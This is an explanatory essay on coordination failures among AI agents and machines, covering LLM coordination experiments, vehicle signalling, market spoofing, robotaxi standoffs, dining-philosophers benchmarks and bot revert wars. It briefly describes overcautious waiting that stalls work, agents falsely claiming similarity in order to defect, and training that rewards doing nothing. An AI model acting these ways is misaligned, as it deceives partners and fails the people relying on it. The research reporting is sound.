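When the prompt stated that the partner was an identical copy, the share of games in which GPT-5.2 removed the wall fell from 75% to about 5%, although it had no consistent code to rely on. A short written rule against arbitrary conventions made the agents choose the wall. In other games, the same rule made them too cautious to build a useful convention as they played.

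Newer models do much better if they have time to prepare. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a program that would play well with an unknown partner, and gave them up to two hours to test and revise it. One task was Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where two cooks work together. The table gives average scores in a layout where the cooks have to form a convention while they work. A "stranger" is a partner produced by a separate run of the same method.

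| Method | With its own partner | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play | 175 | −11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and Astra's and Fable's did best as a pair. The chance to revise probably explains part of the improvement over the cat-and-dog results, since Chirra and colleagues found that consistently good scores with strangers required repeated testing. Memory of the benchmark is an unlikely explanation, at least for Astra, which could not name any of the six standard kitchens. The agents also coped with two new kitchens.

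Hanabi was harder for Fable's programs, which scored about 20 out of 25 with partners of the same kind, while the best specialised systems score above 24. But with a bot that follows the published conventions of human players, those specialised systems scored less than 6 and Fable's programs scored 15. The programs' score with the bot rose to 20 once the model had read the conventions, close to the 21 that two copies of the bot score together.

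### When it pays to differ

*Spreading out* is coordination in which agents gain by choosing differently from one another, as they do in many shared environments. For example, robotaxis looking for a free charger do better by going to different ones, and traders looking for a neglected share do better by picking different shares. Spreading out requires symmetry breaking. Being alike helps agents match, but it makes spreading out harder.

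The same calculation shows how often two agents match and how often they spread out. If two agents choose independently and each picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ*, both pick it with probability *pᵢ*², and the chance that they match is the sum of these squares. With ten equally likely options, this is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. If one option has probability 0.8 and the other nine share the rest equally, it is 0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)², or about 64%, nearly all of it from the favourite. If the two agents are equally lopsided but have different favourites, the chance that they match is the sum, over all ten options, of one agent's probability times the other's. This is about 4%, so the pair spreads out better than two agents that give every option equal probability.

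In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among 16 language models and 301 people. They asked open-ended questions on 12 topics, for example to name any city, colour or positive number. One group of people simply gave an answer. A second group could earn a bonus by giving the same answer as an unknown partner, and a third by giving a different one. The models got equivalent instructions without the bonus, and each model answered every question 50 times under each set.

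| How often two answers agreed | People | A model and its copy | Mixed pairs of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Matching pays | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differing pays | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models gave similar answers even without an incentive to do so, and they also adjusted to the incentive. The number 1 made up 6% of their answers when nothing depended on the choice and 79% when they were rewarded for matching. They were much better than people at matching and much worse at giving different answers. An agreement rate of 27% is what two agents would get by choosing at random, with equal probability, among fewer than four answers, although the models could list many valid ones.

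The models seemed to understand the task. When the task rewarded different answers, their written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer, but two copies that reason alike can easily find the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only 2 percentage points. Ballestero and colleagues got better results by having the models write out up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, which lowered agreement to 12% between copies and 3% in mixed pairs.

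Other adjustments involved a trade-off. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. Raising it to the maximum reduced agreement under all three sets of instructions, which helped the models differ but made them worse at matching. Lowering it did the opposite. Even at the extremes, people were still better at differing and models were still better at matching. The researchers also gave each model 50 *personas*, which described the age, job and education of human participants. Personas brought the models closer to people, but the models were still worse at differing. In mixed pairs, personas made matching worse and did not improve differing.

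The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may spread out better, but the arithmetic will still apply to them.

### Crowding in a freight market

Any number of agents can name the same city without consequence, but a trucking firm fills up and raises its prices when too many agents choose it. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which 50 agents, each with a load to ship, chose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent ranked three firms, and its load went to the first one with room. Firms raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity.

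With OpenAI's model, the favourite firm drew between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on day one, depending on the run. Given the same 20 firms, the other companies' models had the same favourite. The crowd thinned within a week. The three most popular firms started with 79% of first choices and settled at about 42%, compared with 18% when agents chose at random. Shippers that the favourite turned away tried cheap newcomers, giving those firms their first customer ratings. As the shippers spread out, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their gains halved. In runs where prices reacted more slowly, the favourite lost its crowd more slowly but ended up with about the same share. Capacity limits therefore caused most of the spreading, while prices affected its speed.

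The first day's crowding may not be specific to language models. In the run that the study describes in most detail, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable firms, so human shippers with the same list might also have crowded onto it (the study has no human comparison). When all 50 shippers used the same simple scoring formula, only 23% of loads found a truck, compared with roughly 90% with the language models. Mixing models helped a lot with naming cities but little here, perhaps because the city a model names first is arbitrary, while a cheap, reliable firm is a good choice for any model. With all three companies' models in the market, the top three firms' share was 41% instead of 46%, a difference that could be due to chance.

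All the agents also used the same prompt, apart from a stated priority such as cost or reliability. Ezaki and colleagues therefore treat the first-day crowding as a worst case.

How much of the crowding lasted depended on both the rules and the models. With OpenAI's model, the top three firms' final share was 26% when each agent saw a random ten of the firms and 43% when it saw all 20, largely because the favourite then appeared on every list. Google's model reached 51% with the full list, while Anthropic's stayed at 31% or less at every list length. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that what the platform displays matters more than the choice of model, but their figures don't support this, because the gap between Google's and Anthropic's models is at least as large as the effect of any change to the display. However, a platform can control what it displays but not which models its customers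 use.

The most effective change to the display was showing how much room each firm had left that day. The top three firms' share fell from 46% to 29%, and the shippers' gains doubled. The total gain to both sides also rose, because loads that would have found no truck now found one, so the shippers' gains did not come at the trucking firms' expense. On the first day, the chance that two shippers had the same first choice fell from about 31% to 11%. Shippers chose one after another, and the figures changed as trucks filled up, so each agent saw a slightly different market. If all 50 had read the figures at once, they would have seen the same numbers and had no new reason to choose differently.

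## Signals between machines

The display of free capacity that reduced crowding in the simulated freight market was a signal, something one party makes observable and others can use to decide what to do. A signal can convey a *state* (how things are now), an *intention* (what the sender plans to do but may still change), or a *commitment* (a plan the sender would lose something by abandoning).

A car's brake lights show what it is doing, while its turn signals show what the driver means to do next. *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, by Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, takes this comparison from the design writer Donald Norman. The turn signal is more useful for coordination because it gives others time to react, but it doesn't commit the driver, who can cancel it and carry straight on without penalty.

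Feltovich and colleagues also consider how software agents could use each of ten kinds of display that a biologist found in almost all vertebrates. One is the display of indecision, such as pacing back and forth. A driverless car stopped at a junction may be giving way or may be unable to decide what to do, and the two look the same from outside. A signal for indecision would let people or other machines know that the car needs help.

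Drivers also signal by moving. Edging forward shows that a driver means to go, and anyone who can see the car can understand the signal without a radio or shared code. The signal is also hard to fake, because the car is further into the gap, where backing out takes longer and a collision is more likely. But movement is imprecise, since a driver who creeps forward may be claiming a turn or just trying to see round a van. A radio message can carry the car's whole planned path for the next several seconds and can reach a car round the corner. However, it reaches only cars with the right equipment, and a false path is as easy to send as a true one.

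### When to believe a message

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and can't be held to it. Cheap talk can still be believable. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, in *Cheap Talk* (1996), ask whether the sender would want to keep its word if the receiver believed the message, and whether the sender would want to be believed only when the message is true.

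The driver's wave on the one-lane street passes both tests. If the other driver believes the wave and goes, the driver who waved does best to wait. A driver who means to go has no reason to wave, because both cars would then go and crash.

A rational receiver should ignore a crawler's promise to fetch pages sparingly, because the crawler gains by breaking it and a greedy crawler benefits from being believed just as much as an honest one does.

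A *costly signal* is believable because lying would cost more than it gains. Suppose robotaxis can ask other cars to let them through when a passenger is in a hurry. If asking is free, every robotaxi will ask all the time. Now suppose that getting through saves a minute, worth $5 to a hurried passenger and $1 to anyone else, and that each request costs $3. Only robotaxis with hurried passengers will pay, so other cars can believe their requests.

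Honest senders don't always have to lose something to be believed. An operator could put down a deposit that it loses only if it breaks its promise. A deposit worth more than the gain from cheating turns the promise into a commitment, provided that someone can detect a breach and keep the money.

Receivers can check some messages about states. If a car broadcasts a false position, for example, nearby cars can detect the error with their cameras. But the most valuable messages are about things the receiver can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Even an honest message may be wrong. A 2024 report by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, notes that an error in a car's estimate of its own position can cause its messages to place it in the wrong lane.

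### The depot where cars honked at one another

In the summer of 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo parked cars between rides in a lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco. The cars began honking at one another on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. They honked during the day and at night, sometimes at four in the morning. ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) reports that one neighbour had lost more sleep in two weeks than in the previous 20 years.

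heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions of honking among Waymos in a parking lot, caused by a safety feature. Each car sounded its horn when another vehicle reversed slowly towards it, as a human driver would. On a street this is useful because a person backing out may not have looked and will stop on hearing the horn. In the lot, the vehicles backing out were mostly other Waymos. Their sensors presumably had the honking car in view already, so the horn gave them no new information and only disturbed the neighbours.

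Waymo updated the software at least twice, but the honking came back. After a further update, Waymo's director of product and operations, Vishay Nihalani, appeared on a resident's livestream of the lot and said the problem was solved. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* adds that the company had intended the feature for public roads, not parked cars.

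Waymo could solve this alone because it owned every car in the lot. If half of them had belonged to a rival, Waymo's engineers would not have known whether the rival's software responded to horns, and silencing their own cars might have removed a warning that worked.

### One merge, four kinds of message

Standard J3216, from the engineering association SAE International, sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes. A merge shows how they differ. Suppose a car on a ramp is 200 metres from the point where the lanes join and travelling at 20 metres per second. A car on the highway is 300 metres from the same point and travelling at 30 metres per second. Both will get there in ten seconds, but they need to be two seconds apart, and the highway car has priority.

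Class A is *status-sharing*, which FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, sums up as "Here I am, and here is what I see." The highway car broadcasts its position and speed. The ramp car calculates that they would arrive together, so it slows down to arrive after 12 seconds. It then merges at about 13 metres per second into traffic moving at 30. It would slow down even if the highway car were about to change lanes, because a status message contains nothing about the future.

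With *intent-sharing*, class B, the highway car also sends its planned path. If that path includes a lane change in five seconds, the ramp car can keep its speed. Otherwise, the ramp car still has to slow down, but it can do so with more confidence. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that the receiver may have little influence over the sender's intent.

*Agreement-seeking*, class C, allows one car to propose a plan for another. In the procedure that ETSI describes, the ramp car sends the path it will take if no other car helps and the path it would prefer. The highway car can refuse, or it can slow from 30 to 20 metres per second and reach the merge after 12 seconds, two seconds behind the ramp car, which then doesn't have to brake. The highway car accepts either by replying explicitly or by just broadcasting its new path. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (2023) calls the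 second method implicit cooperation. The ramp car then has to infer that the highway car changed its path in response to the request.

Under class D, *prescriptive cooperation*, vehicles receive instructions rather than requests. A roadside unit tells the highway car to slow down and the ramp car to keep going, and both comply. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge of this kind, supported by status or agreement messages. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), prescriptive cooperation depends on a prior understanding that the receiver will obey. A road authority can direct any suitably equipped vehicle, and a fleet's control centre can direct its own vehicles. *CoSafe* (2026), a research design, sends prescribed paths only to automated cars that the roadside unit has flagged as unsafe.

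Status and intent messages match the first two things a signal can convey, but an agreement under class C is weaker than a commitment. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) states that a car may depart from the agreed plan, and that every car must drive competently whatever the others do. If two paths still conflict, perhaps because one car accepts a gap of under a second and the other doesn't, ETSI's fallback is typically for both to slow down. This is safe, but if they slow down equally, their paths still conflict, and more messages help only if something makes the cars respond differently.

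ETSI also describes an extension in which cars attach a cost to each path, from −1 for the sender's best outcome to +1 for the greatest sacrifice it would make. Each manufacturer calculates the number with its own formula. This could work well within one fleet, but between rivals it is unreliable cheap talk, because a company whose cars overstate every sacrifice will give way less often. ETSI expects the numbers to show only a trend, and even that assumes the senders are honest.

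### How much messaging there is in 2026

Few cars can send any of these messages. The industry calls the technology V2X, "vehicle to everything", because it also covers traffic lights and pedestrians' phones. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) puts shipments of new vehicles with V2X at 5.7 million, or about 6% of the roughly 90 million vehicles sold worldwide in a year. Even if 6% of all the cars on a road had V2X, both cars would have it in only about one of every 280 random encounters.

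The equipped cars don't all use the same radio system either. One system, C-V2X, grew from 57% of the units shipped for vehicles in 2022 to 82% in 2025 as China overtook Europe, where carmakers have mostly used an incompatible system. The United States is further behind. 5GAA, an industry association that promotes C-V2X, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the first US "Day One Deployment District" opened in Atlanta in 2025. The Department of Transportation plans nationwide coverage by 2036, but a consultant cited in Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* doubts that carmakers will sign up.

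Equipped cars today mostly exchange status information, for uses such as warning a driver about a hazard ahead. 5GAA places cooperative manoeuvres at the end of its roadmap, after warnings and driver assistance. Cars can negotiate manoeuvres on test tracks. In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026), one car sent a radio request to cut in, and an automated car braked to make room. The cars used a message format that ETSI was still standardising.

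As far as is publicly known, rival robotaxi fleets exchange no messages on the road. Each company's cars treat another company's cars like any other traffic, relying on their lights and movements. SAE's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), disclaims any suggestion that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. That disclaimer covers only safety, and two cars that can only watch each other may get stuck even if they are perfectly safe.

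### Orders that nobody means to fill

Markets have a much richer flow of signals between competitors. When a trader offers to buy 5,000 shares, everyone who reads the order book learns that somebody wants them. The offer is normally a costly signal, because the buyer has to pay if anyone accepts it.

In *spoofing*, a trader exploits this by placing orders they intend to cancel before anyone can accept them. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer is $10.02, with orders for 1,000 shares on each side.

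1. The spoofer places a small, genuine order to sell 100 shares at $10.02.
2. It then places orders to buy 5,000 shares at $9.99. Sellers will deal at $10.00 first, so these orders are unlikely to go through in the next fraction of a second.
3. The buying side's share of all orders jumps from about half to about 85%. Algorithms that read this as a sign of rising demand hurry to buy, and one of them takes the 100 shares at $10.02.
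4. The spoofer cancels the 5,000.
5. It repeats the trick the other way round, with large fake orders to sell, and buys its 100 shares back at $10.00.

The profit is $2, and a program can repeat the cycle thousands of times a day. The method depends on speed, because an order that stands for a minute exposes its owner to a real risk of having to trade, while one that stands for a few milliseconds behind other orders carries almost none. The two look the same in the order book, but the brief one is what game theorists call cheap talk.

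Algorithms could protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring the order book, but they would lose the information in the honest orders. Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman simulated this choice in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017). Traders that learned from the book did well without a spoofer, but a spoofer could move prices by misleading them. When traders could switch strategies in response, fewer used the book, but in most settings some still did, so spoofing remained possible.

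Identifying senders and penalizing deception help restore the signal's value. Traders usually see orders without names, so they can't learn to discount a firm whose large orders always vanish. The exchange knows the names and can connect a firm's cancelled orders on one side of the market with its completed trades on the other. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 outlawed spoofing in futures markets. In 2015, Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under the ban. According to the appeal court's judgment in *United States v. Coscia* (2017), about 36% of his small orders on one exchange were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

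Penalties have to make up for a low chance of detection. If a cycle earns $2 and the authorities catch one in 10,000, the penalty for each cycle they catch has to exceed $20,000. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders as prices move, so prosecutors have to show that the trader intended to cancel from the start. In Coscia's case, the programmer who wrote the software testified that the large orders were decoys. That kind of evidence may not exist for a program that learns by trial and error that large, short-lived orders are profitable.

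### Telling a model that its partner is similar

A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma isn't believable, but information about who the other player is might give an agent a reason to cooperate. If two agents are copies that always decide alike, then when one cooperates, the other does too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether language models act on this idea. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and told it that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours" and that the other agent had the same information. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten decisions from each of nine models at each level.

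When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it was mentioned, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of decisions at 80% similarity, then less and less often until it never cooperated. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

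A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability *b* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then yields 2*b* points on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better once *b* exceeds 50%. When Kundu and colleagues added 3 points for each player whose partner cooperated, the threshold fell to 20%, and the models that responded to similarity began cooperating at much lower scores. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own points, with little about the common good.

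Philosophers disagree about whether the calculation is sound. Some hold that an agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do, and that this is reason enough to cooperate. Others hold that because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, defecting still gives the agent a better result whatever the copy does. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the second way, even at 100%. In a giving-way game, where two cars need to act differently, knowing that the partner will make the same choice doesn't help decide who goes first.

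The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models, either by comparing the models' answers to a set of test questions or by having one model read the other's answers and reasoning and judge how similar the two were. The table shows the average points per player when five of the models played one another with these scores. The average would be 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated.

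| Questions used for the score | Researchers compared answers | Models judged similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision puzzles | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Very hard exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the exam, the models' answers differed so much that almost all of them defected. When the models judged their own similarity, they still rated themselves as highly similar and cooperated, so part of the cooperation came from overestimating how similar they were. GPT-5.2 made a related mistake in the cat-and-dog game when it wrongly trusted an identical copy.

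Such a signal is easy to fake. In the first experiment the percentages had no basis, yet most of the models acted on them. Models also cooperated when the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated those scores as noise, but at a score of 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. An agent that convinces its partner that they are alike, and then defects, gets 3 points instead of 2. Every agent therefore gains by claiming to be similar, so a rational receiver should ignore the claim unless there is evidence for it.

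A trusted third party could measure similarity and vouch for the result, but an accurate score can still mislead. Two agents may run on the same model and agree on every test question, and one owner can then add an instruction telling its agent to defect. The score would have to cover the whole agent, including its instructions, at the moment of play. Kundu and colleagues warn against using similarity signals in deployed systems when nobody can verify them.

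## Conflicts that machines fail to settle

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed three robotaxis from rival companies blocking one another on a narrow street. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, shared the video and identified the cars as a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. A technology news service posted the fullest written account, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网. It describes a white Waymo Jaguar and Zoox's box-shaped vehicle meeting head-on between two rows of parked cars, with the Cybercab also stuck. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward, and the Cybercab backed up to make room but went back and forth several times without freeing any of the cars.

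凤凰网 infers that the problem is structural, with each company's software deciding alone and unable to negotiate with another brand's car. This is plausible, since rival fleets are not known to exchange messages on the road. But neither account includes comment from the three companies, or explains how the cars got out and whether remote staff helped. Major news outlets don't appear to have covered the incident.

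Some apparent standoffs have simpler causes. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* describes two cars that seemed to have hit each other and a third that had stopped on its way towards them. The Auto Wire's *Waymo Robotaxis Get Into Standoff in San Francisco* reports Waymo's explanation that two of the cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn and that a worker came to clear them. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports a case from early November. According to the Cybercab's passenger, one Waymo turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab as a second Waymo came up behind. Both incidents began with a driving error, although in Austin a car still had to back up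 afterwards. Only the October standoff looks like a pure failure to agree on who goes first.

### Stopping, undoing and overwriting

Unlike agents in a deadlock, which are all stuck waiting, those in *endless mutual reversal* keep working, but each one undoes what the other has just done. A *race condition* is a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The kind that matters here starts when an agent checks the situation and then falls behind. By the time it acts, its information is out of date, and it destroys another agent's newer work. (Unlike the traders' race for speed, this is a race that nobody is trying to win.)

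These failures look different from outside. A deadlock is easy to notice because everything stops, though a timer can't distinguish a stuck car from one waiting for a pedestrian. Mutual reversal produces plenty of activity, and each agent's records list one completed task after another. A race condition may give no sign until the damage is done. If the person filming in Austin described the scene correctly, the Cybercab kept moving, so this wasn't strictly a deadlock.

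### Five philosophers and five forks

Computer scientists have studied deadlock since the 1960s using a puzzle by Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose that all five follow the same program in step: pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, eat, put both down. They all pick up their left forks, then reach for right forks that their neighbours are already holding. Nobody puts down a fork before eating, so they all wait forever.

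Telling the philosophers to put their forks down after a minute doesn't help, because all five put them down together and then pick them up again together. This is a *livelock*, in which agents stay busy without making progress.

One remedy is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. In a deadlock, each philosopher would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one held by a neighbour. The numbers would then have to rise at every seat around the table and still return to where they started, which is impossible. The philosophers still run the same program and don't need to exchange messages. The symmetry breaks because the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 starts on the opposite side from everyone else.

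In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the philosophers. At each step, a model saw who held its two forks and how often it had eaten, then chose to grab the left fork, grab the right one, release or wait. When two philosophers reached for the same fork, the one with the lower seat number got it. Any philosopher with both forks ate automatically and put them down. Each model played 20 or 30 episodes of up to 30 steps, without exchanging messages. The table compares five models with a player that picked moves at random.

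| Player | Deadlock, all acting at once | 95% interval | Meals per step, whole table | Deadlock, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0.30 | 0% |

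GPT-5.2 did no better than random play, and the other four models deadlocked clearly more often. Random players have an advantage here because five of them rarely all do the same thing.

The tables run by GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok served nearly 50% more meals than those run by random players. DPBench records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, even though releasing a single fork would end it. Its deadlock rates therefore measure how often the models deadlocked, not whether they could have recovered.

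Acting in turn solved the problem for most players because each could see what the previous one had done. Claude's 60% came instead from waiting too often, as overcautious cars do on the one-lane street. About 36% of its moves in the deadlocked episodes were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini, and time ran out before anyone made progress.

### Changing the rules and keeping the model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, under different conditions. All the philosophers acted simultaneously in every test.

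| Condition | Deadlock | 95% interval | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, no messages | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.53 |
| Told to consider what others will do | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.59 |
| Told to delay at random | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.28 |
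| Told which fork to take first | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers, no messages | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6% | 1.11 |

A single round of messages probably changed so little because all five philosophers write their messages before reading anyone else's. Copies of one model can all announce the same plan, and must then move without knowing how the others will react to the clash. With three rounds, they can revise their plans and see each other's revisions. Even then, they did what they had announced only about 76% of the time.

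The ordering rule in the experiment was simpler than numbering the forks. Philosophers in even-numbered seats took the right fork first, and those in odd-numbered seats took the left. The table can only get stuck if everyone holds a left fork or everyone holds a right one, and the rule prevents both. At a table of five, it also produced more meals than any other change. It required no extra calls to the model, whereas three rounds of messages multiplied the number of calls by four to five.

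The result with ten philosophers is less encouraging than it looks, because the benchmark counts a deadlock only when every philosopher is stuck at once, which is less likely at a bigger table. It therefore misses smaller conflicts that would still be a problem on a street, such as two cars blocking each other while eight others drive on.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than a model's capability, determines whether the model deadlocks. Their figures support the claim about the protocol for Gemini, but they tested most of the conditions only on that model. The choice of model evidently matters too, because under identical rules GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%, and the intervals around those rates are far apart.

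### What newer models did

A second study by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (June 2026), used newer models and a somewhat different game. In each round, the philosophers took turns in a shuffled order, and eating was a separate move. Episodes lasted only five rounds, and a first meal took at least three turns. Each model played 30 episodes at a table of five. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, GPT-5.4 in 53%, and Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in 87%.

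GPT-5.2 never deadlocked in DPBench when the philosophers acted in turn, but its successor deadlocked in half of the episodes here. The difference between the games could easily explain this, so these numbers are not good evidence of a trend.

The study's main warning is about how to measure success. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes, but its philosophers never ate, while Claude's together ate about 2.6 meals per episode. Mistral still scored 0.83 on the study's combined measure, close to Claude's 0.87, because avoiding deadlock earned a bonus whether or not anyone ate. A robotaxi company that counted only standoffs could likewise improve its record by having its cars avoid narrow streets or wait at the entrance.

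The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on this combined score for 16 steps. The trained version deadlocked in 90% of episodes and ate less than it had before training. One short run is limited evidence, but it gives no sign that training alone solves the problem when the score rewards doing nothing.

### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia's volunteers run *bots*, programs that repair links, remove vandalism and do other chores. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted how often bots in 13 language editions reverted one another's edits (restored an earlier version of the page) between 2001 and 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, compared with an average of 3 for people.

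This gap doesn't mean that bots clashed more readily than people, because bots make far more edits and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. But pairs of bots were more likely than pairs of people to revert each other back and forth, typically at intervals of about a month, and some continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that this happened because volunteers run their bots separately, without a formal mechanism for coordinating them.

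The study attracted a lot of press coverage and a detailed rebuttal, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017). The rebuttal examined what bots were doing in 561,936 cases, from seven language editions, where one bot had reverted another's edit to an article. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back. The median revert came 62 days after the original edit.

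One of their examples concerns a page called "Japan-United States relations", which only forwards readers to the main article. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the main article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page to match. Later that year, another editor removed the spaces, and another bot, DarknessBot, changed the forwarding page back. This counts as one bot reverting another, but both were running the same code, and either would have made the other's edit. If anyone disagreed, it was the two editors, though Wikipedia's style guide may have changed between their edits.

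About 96% of the reverts were upkeep of this kind, on forwarding pages and links between languages. In 2013, for example, a program called Addbot removed 146,614 links that other bots had added, because a central database had made them redundant. Wikipedia's bot approval committee had approved the job in advance. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts between bots.

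Both researchers were veteran Wikipedia editors who had worked for the foundation behind the site, so they had some interest in defending how it governs bots. Their correction is still persuasive, because they knew how to distinguish conflict between bots from routine maintenance and they published their data and code. Tsvetkova and colleagues also believed that the conflict they had measured ended when the links moved to the database.

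The correction also shows how hard it is to detect conflicts between bots automatically. Geiger and Halfaker selected reverts made within 180 days of the original edit that involved the same two bots more than once on the same page. Of roughly 30,600 such reverts, only about 3,000 might have been conflicts. An alarm triggered by that pattern would have been wrong about nine times out of ten, because the log records the bots' actions but not their owners' intentions.

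The real conflicts were few but persistent. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that repeated the title. FrescoBot, which shortened such links wherever it found them, edited Mathbot's lists every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, until somebody raised it on a discussion page and Mathbot's developer changed the program. Neither owner cared about the long form, but the bots had no way to find that out.

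A bug caused a faster conflict in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had disappeared, but on some pages it deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the reference, and CyberBot II broke it again. The two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on one article. CyberBot II labelled its edits as rescues, so anyone who relied on those labels would have thought it was working well. Several editors complained, and the bot's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

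### An old plan that overwrote a new one

On the night of 19 October 2025, a race condition cut customers off from DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so the disruption spread and lasted into the following afternoon.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it began. Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address book. The machines behind that name change constantly, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner keeps producing new plans, each of which lists the machines that the name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect from separate locations, so that updates continue if one location fails. Two of these copies, here called A and B, caused the outage between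 them:

1. Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in force, and started work. Then it ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B put one of them into effect everywhere.
3. B began deleting plans that were much older than its own. At the same time, A finally reached DynamoDB's main address and installed its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
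4. B's clean-up then deleted A's plan for being too old, although it was now the plan in use. That left DynamoDB's entry in the address book empty.

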